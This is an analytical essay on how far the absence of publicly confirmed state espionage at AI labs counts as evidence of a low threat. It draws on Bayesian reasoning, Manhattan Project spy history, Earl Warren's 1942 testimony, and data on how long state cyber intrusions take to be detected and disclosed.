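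Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focused mainly on training methods and design ideas, which they call algorithmic insights. The workshop's participants ranked human spying as the most serious threat to these insights. A lab's network monitoring would not pick up a conversation over dinner, so the selection argument is stronger for methods than for weights.

The labs prepare their staff for this kind of approach. According to Mint's Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground, where both have brought a child. The report does not say that this happened. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

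### What Coxon and Watt had to go on

Jacob Coxon told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David in October 2026 that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, which goes further than saying that spies would be hard to see. Asked how sure he was, he answered "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself.

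Coxon's two main reasons, as Infobae reports them, were that people inside the labs talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies do not run background checks on staff who work on what might become a superweapon. He also argued more generally that China advances quickly by copying and stealing from the United States. He described no incident, named no suspect and produced no document, and he acknowledged that he is not a specialist in security procedures.

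An insider's belief is evidence only as far as his job gave him access to the relevant facts. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would know how many colleagues can see valuable methods, how freely they discuss them, and what checks he went through himself, so he is a useful witness on how easy spying would be. The people more likely to know whether anyone has done it are the security team, which investigates odd behaviour, and the FBI, which might warn a lab about an employee. Nothing he said suggests that he had seen their work. The jokes don't help much, since frequent warnings about spies could prompt them at any company.

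Coxon may have based his 90 percent on facts that everyone has: thousands of new employees, a large foreign intelligence service and light vetting. That reasoning might be sound, but readers can do it themselves, so they should not count his confidence as additional evidence. The claim also supports his wider case for slowing down, because he argues that an American lead is worth little if China can steal the results. Even if he is right, reporting on a lab's plans falls far short of stealing a model.

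After the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden microphone, the security consultant Randy Watt said in a report carried by Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He gave no figures to support this estimate. His firm sells threat assessments, so he has experience of such cases, but also a financial interest in companies being worried. The report does not indicate that he had inside knowledge of the OpenAI investigation.

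Watt's remark amounts to a claim about how often companies catch spies. If they catch one in seven, there are six others on average for each one caught, but if they catch half, there is only one. A single arrest can't show which rate is right, so Watt would need to know how many more spies turned up after the first in other cases. His rule also applies only if the man arrested was a spy, which no court has found. Nor does the rule help interpret a lack of known cases. Before the arrest, no spies had been caught at OpenAI, so the rule would have put the number of uncaught spies there at zero, whether or not there were any.

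### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a precedent with a known outcome. It employed more than 100,000 people under strict secrecy. At the end of 1945, the public knew of no Soviet spy in it.

Officials knew somewhat more. In 1943 an FBI microphone in the home of a Communist organiser had picked up someone from the project's Berkeley laboratory passing on information. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the allied laboratory in Montreal. But officials had not discovered the Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The number that the public knew about grew over the next 74 years:

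| Date | Soviet spies at Los Alamos publicly known | Newly exposed | What led to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 0 | – | – |
| February 1950 | 1 | Klaus Fuchs | Decrypted Soviet cables, then his confession |
| June 1950 | 2 | David Greenglass | The confession of the courier he shared with Fuchs |
| 1995–96 | 3 | Theodore Hall | The release of decrypted Soviet cables |
| 2019 | 4 | Oscar Seborer | Historians' work in declassified FBI files |

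Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before the first test. British security cleared him more than once, and after the war he ran the theoretical physics division at Britain's atomic research centre. American codebreakers eventually found one of his reports in a wartime Soviet cable. He confessed in January 1950, and the public learned of his spying when police arrested him the next month, more than eight years after it began.

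Hall's case shows how a government can know about a spy and keep quiet. He was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he approached the Soviets in October 1944. The codebreakers found his name in a cable, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He admitted nothing, and the government did not want to reveal the cables in court, so it never charged him. The public learned what he had done about 51 years after he began, when the National Security Agency released the cables.

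By the end of 1945, Moscow had the design of the Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb from several sources, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Yet someone relying on the lack of reported breaches at the time would have concluded that the project had kept its secret. In July 1949, the CIA still thought that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The missed espionage only partly explains the error, because the CIA's estimate also relied on guesses about Soviet uranium supplies.

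However, people cite the Manhattan Project because its spies were eventually discovered. A secret programme that no spy entered doesn't make a memorable example, so famous cases show that silence can hide a theft but not how often it does.

American officers on the same project also feared German spies, and the public heard of none of those either. After the war, the Allies had Germany's records and held ten of its nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, where hidden microphones recorded their astonishment at the news of Hiroshima. No sign has emerged since that a German spy got anywhere near the design of the bomb. In 1945, then, newspaper readers had heard of neither Soviet nor German spies in the project, and could not have known that the Soviets had penetrated it deeply while the Germans had failed.

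The long delays for Fuchs and Hall also exaggerate how long the whole project appeared free of spies. Canada announced in February 1946 that it had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and British police arrested Nunn May in March, about four and a half years after Fuchs began spying. When a state runs many spies, one public exposure ends the silence, and the first can come long before the others. The same would apply to an AI lab with several state spies, so a long silence is somewhat harder to reconcile with widespread infiltration than with a single well-placed source.

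Conditions have also changed since 1945. Wartime censorship kept the American press away from the bomb, whereas reporters now write about AI labs every day. Fuchs and Hall had legitimate access and carried away knowledge, so their cases are still relevant to the theft of training methods, but less so to the copying of a huge file of weights. The evidence that exposed the two men came from Soviet communications rather than from the laboratory's own security staff.

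### What could count against the view

If people who believe in hidden spies expect to see no confirmed breaches, and the discovery of a spy would also prove them right, then no outcome can count against their belief, and so none can support it. Jervis found that analysts of Iraq's weapons made this mistake.

The selection argument avoids this problem only if it is limited to the conclusion that the absence of confirmed breaches is no reason to think the threat is low. That absence is also no reason to think the threat is high, so a high estimate needs other support, such as what states have stolen from other industries, how much they want what the labs have, or how easily outsiders have got into the labs.

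Someone who holds the modest view should be able to say what would lower their estimate. After the war, Germany's records reduced fears of German atomic spying. The nearest equivalent today would be a defector or a leak from the spying side. In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the state, that described its targets. If similar files from a unit with orders to collect AI secrets recorded years of failed attempts on the leading labs, they would be real evidence of a lower threat. Anyone who dismissed them by insisting that a different unit must have succeeded would no longer be treating the question as one that evidence can settle.

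## How much an absence of evidence can prove

How strongly the lack of confirmed breaches counts as evidence of a low threat depends on the visibility of a breach, q, which is the probability that a real breach would have become public by now. If every state breach became public, an empty record would rule breaches out, but if almost none did, the record would look empty whatever states were doing. For values of q in between, probability theory implies that an empty record is some evidence against breaches and not a sign of hidden spies.

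### The basic rule

Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds, a state has breached an AI lab once. If q is 0.1, one breach in ten has come out by now, so 50 are public knowledge. Of the other 950 worlds, 450 contain a hidden breach. Someone who initially put the probability of a breach at 50 percent should therefore lower it to 47 percent (450 out of 950) after learning that none has been confirmed.

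Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if there was a breach than if there wasn't. If there was one breach, the probability of silence is 1 − q. If there was none, silence is certain, assuming that nobody ever confirms a breach that didn't happen. So:

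odds of a breach after the silence = odds before × (1 − q)

The effect of finding no confirmed breaches depends on q, the chance that a breach would be publicly confirmed. A 50 percent starting probability of a breach falls to 47 percent if q is 0.1, to 33 percent if q is 0.5, and to 9 percent if q is 0.9. Lowering it to 5 percent would require a q of about 0.95. Anyone who says the absence of confirmed breaches makes a breach very unlikely must therefore believe that nearly all breaches are publicly confirmed, or must have thought a breach unlikely to begin with.

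The formula also shows that silence can't make a breach more probable, since 1 − q is never more than 1. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI risk, gives the general reason. A person's present estimate is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after each possible observation. If q is 0.5, someone whose estimate is 50 percent should expect a 25 percent chance of a confirmed breach, which would raise it to 100 percent, and a 75 percent chance of silence, which would lower it to 33 percent. The weighted average is 50 percent. If a confirmed breach would raise the estimate, silence has to lower it, though perhaps by very little.

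The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), separates whether an observation is evidence from how strong that evidence is. His main example is fossils. If finding a fossil halfway between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But few animals turn into fossils, and people have dug up only a small part of those, so failing to find one is very weak evidence, while finding one could be strong evidence.

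Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has holes so wide that small fish swim through. Catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the lake has small ones, because the net would catch only large fish either way. People who completely dismiss the absence of confirmed state breaches at AI labs are assuming a net like that, with q at exactly zero. This may be nearly right for a state's best operations, but investigators do sometimes catch even skilled state hackers.

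Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when finding it was highly expected. Geologists who study the distant past use missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any, and Brewer defends the practice because it helps them examine the other assumptions their hypothesis depends on. Under the rule above, silence is still weak evidence when q is low. But Brewer's suggestion fits the labs well, because the most useful response to the silence may be to investigate how often state breaches become known.

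### Earl Warren's argument

On 21 February 1942, two and a half months after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. He said that the state had seen no sabotage since the war began, and that many people took this to mean none was planned. According to the transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, he called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that a fifth column, a secret body of enemy supporters inside the country, was waiting for an agreed date. The chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to give themselves away early. Warren agreed, saying that scattered sabotage would have alerted the authorities and spoiled the larger attack.

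Yudkowsky treats this as a plain error. Two quiet months were possible if a fifth column existed but certain if it didn't, so the quiet should have made Warren less sure that there was one.

On a more generous reading, Warren was weighing three possibilities. Suppose he started with a 40 percent probability that there was no fifth column, 40 percent that there was a disorganised one with an 80 percent chance of having sabotaged something by February, and 20 percent that there was a disciplined one that was sure to wait. After the quiet months, the probability of a disorganised one falls from 40 to 12 percent, and the probability of a disciplined one rises from 20 to 29 percent. If Warren thought a coordinated attack would do far more damage than scattered sabotage, he could consistently have become more worried.

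Even then, the probability that a fifth column exists falls from 60 to 41 percent. No fifth column remains twice as likely as a disciplined one, because quiet is equally likely in either case. Warren therefore needed some reason other than the quiet to think a disciplined fifth column was more likely than none.

Warren offered maps of land that people of Japanese descent owned or farmed near airfields, power lines and aircraft factories. When a congressman asked whether they might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren conceded this was possible but doubted it. He also cited a second absence of evidence. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever reported disloyalty to them, and none had. Warren found this almost unbelievable, but residents would also have had nothing to report if no one in their community was disloyal.

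The government consistently conceded that it had no evidence of sabotage, espionage or fifth-column activity by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast in February 1942, according to the official commission report on the National Park Service website. General John DeWitt, the Army commander there, also admitted that there had been no sabotage, but called that "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. According to the National Park Service account, congressmen used the same argument against witnesses who defended Japanese Americans, and the witnesses could not answer it well because they did not know what had happened in Hawaii. The Army removed about 120,000 people from their homes. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, eventually wrote that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty", as quoted in the Virginia Quarterly Review.

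Anyone who says the lack of confirmed breaches at AI labs shows how good China's spies are is repeating Warren's argument. Saying only that any spies at the labs must be careful does not repeat it, because that leaves open whether there are any.

### Many breaches and one breach

The chance that every breach stays hidden shrinks as the number of breaches grows. If states have carried out n breaches, and each has an independent chance q of becoming public, the probability that all of them are still hidden is (1 − q)^n. If q is 0.1, that probability is 0.90 for one breach, 0.35 for ten and 0.04 for thirty. So even if only one breach in ten becomes public, the absence of any public breach is strong evidence against thirty breaches but very weak evidence against one.

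The breaches may not be independent, though. A hacking group could get into ten labs through one flaw in a shared supplier's software. All ten breaches would then stay hidden unless somebody discovered the flaw, which might expose them all. In that case the ten count as one breach in the calculation, and the probability that none comes to light is 0.90 rather than 0.35.

Uncertainty about the intruders' skill has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the operators who go after AI labs are never detected, so q is zero, and a 50 percent chance that q is 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the probability that ten breaches all stay hidden is 0.55, and for thirty it is 0.50 instead of the 0.04 that a fixed q of 0.1 gives. It can't fall below 0.50 however many breaches there are, because there is a 50 percent chance that q is zero. This is a good reason not to multiply probabilities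 together and conclude that widespread spying is impossible.

Even if labs cooperate, the probability that no alarm ever goes off is 0.35, as long as the alarms are independent. If an alarm at one lab prompts the other nine to search their own systems, more breaches will come out, but only after the first one does.

### How long a breach takes to come out

A breach that happened last month is unlikely to be public yet, so visibility depends on time as well as secrecy. To account for both, let p be the share of breaches that anyone will ever publicly confirm, m the average reporting lag for those breaches, in years, and T the length of the exposure window, the period in which states have had a strong reason to target the labs.

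Two simplifying assumptions give a formula. A breach is equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, and one that will eventually come out has the same chance of doing so in every month that it is still secret. The lag then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. A breach of this kind that happened s years ago has come out by now with probability 1 − e^(−s/m), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over every age from zero to T, and multiplying by p, gives:

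q = p[1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))]

With an average lag of three years and a window of three years, q is 0.37p. The typical breach in that window is only a year and a half old, so most of the breaches that will come out have not done so yet. With a one-year window, q is 0.15p, so the public would have heard of only 15 percent of breaches even if all of them eventually came out. With a ten-year window, it would have heard of 71 percent.

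Either assumption could make the estimate of q wrong. If states have been trying harder lately, most breaches are recent and q is lower than the formula suggests. q also depends on how the lags are spread, not just on their average. Suppose that nine breaches in ten come out after exactly one year and the tenth after 21 years. The average is still three years, but in a three-year window the public would have heard of 60 percent of the breaches that will ever come out, not 37 percent. A few famous spies who stayed hidden for decades can therefore raise the average lag and make the silence look less informative than it is.

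### Estimating how often breaches happen

A government deciding how much to spend on protecting the labs will want to know how often states break in, and silence is evidence about that too. Compare two hypotheses, that states breach AI labs twice a year on average, or only 0.2 times a year, which is once every five years. Suppose that someone gives each a 50 percent probability, that p is 0.5 and m is three years, and that breaches happen independently at a steady rate. Over a window of T years, the expected number of confirmed breaches is the rate times T times q. If that number is x, the probability of none is e^(−x), and the probability of exactly one is x times e^(−x). For a three-year window, q is 0.18, with these results:

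| | 2 breaches a year | 0.2 breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expected confirmed breaches | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Probability of none confirmed | 33% | 90% |
| Probability of exactly one confirmed | 37% | 10% |

Three years without a publicly confirmed breach are 0.37 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so they reduce the 50 percent belief in the higher rate to 27 percent. One such year reduces it only to 47 percent, because few breaches would have happened by then even at the higher rate, and the public would have had almost no chance to hear about them.

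A single confirmed case in three years would raise the belief to 79 percent, because exactly one case is 3.7 times as probable at the higher rate. A reader who was at 27 percent after three years without a confirmed case would have to move to 79 percent when the first one came out. Whether there has been a case also depends on what counts as confirmed. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. If the US government attributed the bugging to the Saudi state, it could count as the single case, provided that the two rates had included insiders from the start.

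The silence has a weaker effect on the probability that any breach has happened. In this example, the probability of at least one breach in three years falls from 72 to 55 percent, while the expected number of breaches falls by half, from 3.3 to 1.7. Someone can therefore take the silence as decent evidence that breaches are rare and still think at least one has probably happened.

### Few breaches and a serious threat

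Breaches can be rare because states seldom try or because defences are good. Twenty serious attempts a year with a 1 percent chance of success each produce an average of 0.2 breaches a year, and so do two attempts with a 10 percent chance each. If the labs facing twenty attempts let their defences weaken until one in ten succeeded, they would average two breaches a year. A lack of confirmed breaches is therefore not enough to distinguish determined states that meet good defences from states that hardly try. Evidence about failed attempts, such as the malicious emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024, can help, as can evidence about the defences.

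The Indian Express, citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details behind many projects. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

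If those employees are right, good defences can't explain several years without a confirmed theft of OpenAI's methods. Either few states tried, or some succeeded and nobody confirmed it. This argument doesn't extend to weights, because a lab can guard them closely while leaving its code open to most of the staff. Lax controls also make spying harder to notice, because an employee reading for a foreign government doesn't stand out when hundreds of people are allowed to read almost everything.

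The intruder's skill also affects how visible a breach is. Sober examines when evidence carries over along a chain of causes, which here runs from threat to breach to public confirmation. If a greater threat makes breaches more likely, and a breach makes a confirmation more likely, then a confirmation is evidence of a greater threat, provided the threat affects confirmation only through breaches. That condition probably fails for espionage, since a more capable state gets in more often and also hides better.

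Suppose a clumsy state breaches labs twice a year and half of its breaches are confirmed within the year, while a skilled state breaches them four times a year and only one in twenty is confirmed within the year. The expected number of confirmed breaches is 1 for the clumsy state and 0.2 for the skilled one, so the probability of a year with no confirmed breaches is 37 percent for the clumsy state and 82 percent for the skilled one. Such a year is therefore evidence for the skilled state over the clumsy one, even though the skilled state breaches labs twice as often. It is even stronger evidence for a state that does nothing, for which the probability is 100 percent. An observer should therefore lower their estimate of clumsy state spying much more than their estimate of the overall threat.

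### The quantities in dispute

Two people can accept every formula here and still disagree about what the absence of confirmed breaches at AI labs means, because they use different numbers. The next table starts from the example in which three years without a confirmed breach reduced the belief in two breaches a year to 27 percent. Each row changes only one number from that example.

| What changes | Belief in the higher rate after the silence |
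|---|---|
| Share ever confirmed (p) is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 45% |
| Share ever confirmed (p) is 0.9 | 14% |
| Average reporting lag (m) is 10 years instead of 3 | 41% |
| Average reporting lag (m) is 1 year | 14% |
| Exposure window (T) is 1 year instead of 3 | 47% |
| Exposure window (T) is 5 years | 9% |
| Belief in the higher rate at the start is 90% instead of 50% | 77% |
| Belief in the higher rate at the start is 10% | 4% |

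The absence of confirmed breaches is reassuring only if most breaches become public fairly quickly and states have wanted what the labs hold for several years. If any one of these assumptions is badly wrong, the absence is weak evidence of a low threat. The rate of breaches each person expected beforehand matters at least as much, and it has to be estimated from what states have done to other industries, because the absence itself can't be used to estimate it. Similarly, p and m have to be estimated from intrusions that eventually became public, and T from when the labs became worth stealing from.

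## How often state intrusions are noticed, and how long the public waits

A state breach is publicly confirmed only if someone detects the intrusion, investigators can then tell which state was behind it, and the victim or a government says so in public. The share of state breaches that are ever confirmed, p, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If each were 70 percent, p would be only 34 percent. Each step also takes time, and the delays add up to the reporting lag, which averages m. Security firms publish figures on detection, but attribution and disclosure are easier to judge from individual cases.

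### From the break-in to the newspaper

Intruders were in the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. They came back every few weeks to look for new data and mainly wanted chip designs, NL Times reports. NXP learned of them in January 2020 from the airline Transavia, a KLM subsidiary. Hackers had tried to get into Transavia's reservation systems in September 2019. Transavia noticed a month later and called in the security firm Fox-IT, whose investigators saw connections between the hackers and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters.

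According to SC Media, nobody would have detected the attack on NXP without the one on the airline. That may be too strong, since NXP could have found the intruders later by itself. But the case shows that when a group attacks many targets, discovery at one can expose its intrusions at others. A group that broke into a single AI lab and nowhere else could not be caught this way.

Attribution is harder because investigators seldom have direct proof of who sent an intruder. When hackers stole about 19,000 files from Volkswagen, the signs of Chinese involvement were internet addresses in Beijing near the military intelligence service, familiar spying software, and what looked like regular working hours, according to heise online's *Presumably Chinese industrial spies stole VW data on e-drive technology*. These clues support each other, but other hackers can use the same software or take over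 a computer in Beijing. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos raised the possibility of a hijacked computer in a break-in at Nortel, a Canadian telephone equipment maker.

Even a victim that is fairly sure who broke in may prefer not to name a government. Volkswagen, whose largest market had long been China, confirmed the break-in when reporters asked but declined to comment on the suspects.

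Disclosure also depends on money and law. F5, an American company whose equipment directs network traffic for governments and large firms, learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers had long had access to its systems. On 12 September the Justice Department decided that a delay in telling the public was justified, and F5 reported the breach to regulators on 15 October, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025). F5 attributed the breach to a "nation-state" without naming it. The company's shares fell by more than 10 percent the day after the report, and a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal (2025) cited unnamed people who blamed China. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

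F5 had to report because US rules in force since December 2023 require listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents soon after judging them material, unless the government allows a delay. Those rules did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the following years because they were private companies. NXP, which is listed, had mentioned a breach in several annual reports and said it expected no material effect on its business. It later confirmed that intellectual property had been stolen and said it had not told the public because it saw little risk of anyone replicating its work from the data. An AI lab whose training methods were stolen could also stay silent for this reason, even if the risk of replication was high.

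### Criminals make noise

Many data thieves reveal themselves, because an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid and a thief selling customer data has to tell potential buyers what is on offer. After criminals hacked the Berlin department store KaDeWe in November 2023, the stolen data appeared on the darknet, where criminals trade anonymously. The spies who hacked Volkswagen published nothing, and the public learned of the intrusion almost ten years after the company did.

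The difference is visible in the figures that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes from its investigations each year. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim found the first evidence itself in 52 percent of the cases from 2025, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outsider such as a customer, a security firm or the police told it in 34 percent, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14 percent. In ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the attackers were the most common source of the news:

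| Who first alerted the victim | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware | All other cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% | 52–57% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% | 34–43% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% | 0–14% |

The last column follows from the other two. If attackers reveal themselves in 44 percent of ransomware cases and in 14 percent of all cases, ransomware can make up at most about 32 percent of the total. If it makes up that much, attackers revealed themselves in none of the other cases, and outsiders gave the first warning in 43 percent of those. The other cases include a lot of ordinary theft, so they are only a rough guide to espionage, but they suggest that many victims of quieter intruders depend on someone outside the company to tell them.

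Anyone can find an exposed database, by contrast, by searching the internet for machines that don't require a password. Security researchers do this constantly because a good find builds their reputation, and Wiz Research found DeepSeek's open database this way. This kind of discovery doesn't depend on an intruder making a mistake, because the database is visible whether or not anyone has accessed it.

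Unlike an extortionist, a spy benefits from going unnoticed. Once the victim notices, it can shut the intruder out, change its designs and ask its government for sanctions. A stolen chip design or training method is also worth more to the thief while the owner thinks it is still secret. Some state operations are conspicuous, as when North Korean groups steal money or Russian groups leak politicians' emails, but in those cases the attention serves a purpose or can't be avoided.

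So the lack of publicity is good evidence that no extortion gang has stolen a leading lab's weights, unless the lab paid quickly and the gang kept quiet. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has done so.

### How long intruders stay

Across all of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the median time between an intruder's entry and discovery (the dwell time) was 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the regime. The figure for IT workers is relevant to the labs too, because Anthropic has disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

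The overall median stay had been 11 days in 2024, and Mandiant attributes the increase since then largely to espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the attacker groups it tracked in its cases, and technology became the industry with the most investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a growing difference between criminals, who try to do damage fast, and spies, who try to stay as long as possible. Companies got better at noticing intruders themselves in the same year that the typical intruder stayed longer.

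The most patient spies in Google's recent findings used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM. They went undetected for 393 days on average, mostly in American law firms, technology companies and business service providers, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). The 393 days is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it isn't directly comparable with the median of 122 days. The intruders sought some of the things a spy would want from an AI lab. In multiple cases they downloaded source code from the victims' internal stores, and at some companies they targeted developers' mailboxes.

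Intrusions were often discovered too late to establish what had happened. Many companies keep logs of activity on their systems for only 90 days. If such a company discovers an intruder who has been there for 393 days, it has no logs from the first 303. Yoder and colleagues found that in many cases there was no evidence left of how the intruders had got in. In several others, the intruders had already removed the program from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

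After a breach, companies often say they found no evidence that anyone accessed their most valuable files. This is strong evidence that the files are safe if the company has complete logs for the whole period, but weak evidence if the logs begin months after the intruder arrived. According to Claims Journal, F5's intruders were virtually inactive for more than a year, and one person briefed on the incident said hackers typically do this to wait until the victim's logs have been deleted. An AI lab can keep logs for longer than most companies do at a small cost compared with a training run, so knowing how far back a lab's logs go would help outsiders judge its claim to have found no evidence of access.

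Attribution took additional months in this case. In September 2025, Google said it suspected the group was linked to China but considered it distinct from Silk Typhoon, a name others had used for the same hackers. Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against government and IT orgs* (2025) reports that the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attributed the use of BRICKSTORM to China in December.

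These dwell times cover only intrusions that someone found, so they can't show how many went unnoticed. If companies detected half of all intrusions, after four months on average, and never detected the rest, the published figure would be four months. It would be the same if they detected only one in twenty at the same speed. Mandiant's data also covers only cases in which a company called for help, which leaves out firms that handle a breach alone or never notice one.

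The figures also leave out the slowest discoveries, which haven't happened yet. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep uncovering traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years after its announcement. If Google is right, the average of 393 days will rise as the remaining victims find out.

### Five intrusions from entry to publicity

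Long-running intrusions that are now public show how much time can pass between discovery and disclosure. The table below gives the dates for Nortel, Volkswagen, NXP, F5 and SolarWinds, an American software company whose updates Russian spies used to get into its customers' networks.

| Victim | Entry | Discovery | Public account of the break-in | Entry to discovery | Discovery to publicity | Total |
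|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | February 2012 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Volkswagen | 2011 | June 2014 | April 2024 | 3 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| NXP | Late 2017 | January 2020 | November 2023 | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | December 2020 | 15 months | A few days | 15 months |
| F5 | Late 2023 | August 2025 | October 2025 | 21 months | 2 months | 23 months |

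Several of these dates are uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Had Deep Access Inside Nortel for Nearly a Decade* says that the hackers had been in Nortel's systems since at least 2000, so the true lag may be longer. The date of F5's break-in comes from unnamed people whom the company had briefed. SolarWinds later found signs that its intruders had been looking around as early as January 2019, which would add eight months to its lag. NXP found out about its breach only in January 2020 and mentioned a breach in its annual reports before the newspaper NRC described it in November 2023, so the lag from the break-in to NXP's first acknowledgement is between two and six years.

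The average total is just under seven years, about 2.4 before discovery and 4.4 after it, so in these cases most of the delay came after the victims had noticed. Nortel is the extreme example. Brian Shields, a former employee who had led the internal investigation, said that the hackers "had access to everything", and according to an internal report, the company did nothing to keep them out beyond resetting seven stolen passwords. *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012) recounts that the breach became public only when Shields spoke to the Wall Street Journal, three years after Nortel filed for bankruptcy. Volkswagen's staff watched their intruders for months, then shut down much of the network on a weekend in April 2015 and wiped more than 90 servers. The company told the public nothing about it until German reporters obtained internal documents, whose contents they published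 in April 2024 (Table.Media, *Chinese hackers spied on VW*, 2024).

The table uses a looser standard of public confirmation than the one applied to AI labs, which requires a victim or a government to name the state responsible. Only SolarWinds clearly meets the stricter standard, because the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, 19 months after the break-in. F5 is borderline because the company blamed a state without naming it, and US agencies later tied the hackers' program to China. The public accounts of Nortel and Volkswagen come from a former employee, internal documents and outside experts. For NXP, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor, but the council is a think tank, not a government or the victim.

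By that standard, three of the best-known thefts of technology by suspected state hackers would not count as confirmed state breaches. A reader who counts them for other industries should also count a state intrusion at an AI lab if a newspaper documents it well.

### What the five cases imply about m

Both p and m depend on what counts as confirmation. If a press account backed by the victim's acknowledgement or internal documents is enough, all five cases count and the average lag is about seven years. If an official source has to name the state, Nortel, Volkswagen and NXP are still unconfirmed, so they reduce p and drop out of the average lag. The average for the remaining two cases is less than two years, but it leaves out most of the five.

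These five cases can be used to estimate how many intrusions become public within a three-year window without choosing a curve for the delays. If an intrusion begins at a random moment in the window, it has a 58 percent chance of being public by the end if its lag matches that of SolarWinds, and a 36 percent chance if it matches that of F5. The chance is zero for the other three lags, which are longer than three years. The average across the five is 19 percent, and the lag formula with m at seven years also gives 0.19p. Requiring an official to name the state lowers the average to 17 percent if F5 counts and to 9 percent if it doesn't.

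These percentages depend heavily on which cases are in the table. Microsoft disclosed both state intrusions into its systems about two months after they began. Adding them to the five cases raises the average from 19 to 40 percent. If someone starts with a 50 percent probability that a state has breached a lab once, three years without a publicly reported breach would lower it to 45 percent using the lower average and 37 percent using the higher one.

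The sample has biases that push in opposite directions. Journalists are more likely to write about break-ins that lasted a long time, so famous cases probably have longer lags than ordinary ones. Mandiant's data support this, since its median time to discovery for espionage is 122 days, while all five cases in the table took more than a year to discover.

The table omits breaches that are still hidden, which have the longest lags, and this matters most for recent years. As of late 2026, a break-in from late 2023 could be in the table only if it became public within three years, whereas one from 2000 could be there even if it took 25 years. The shorter lags of F5 and SolarWinds are therefore weak evidence that companies now find and report spies faster. The disclosure rules are better evidence of that, at least for listed companies.

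The table also includes only breaches that eventually came to light, so 19 and 40 percent are upper limits on the visibility of breaches as a whole. Nobody knows how many breaches never come to light, but if there are as many of them as there are in the table, the figures halve to about 10 and 20 percent.

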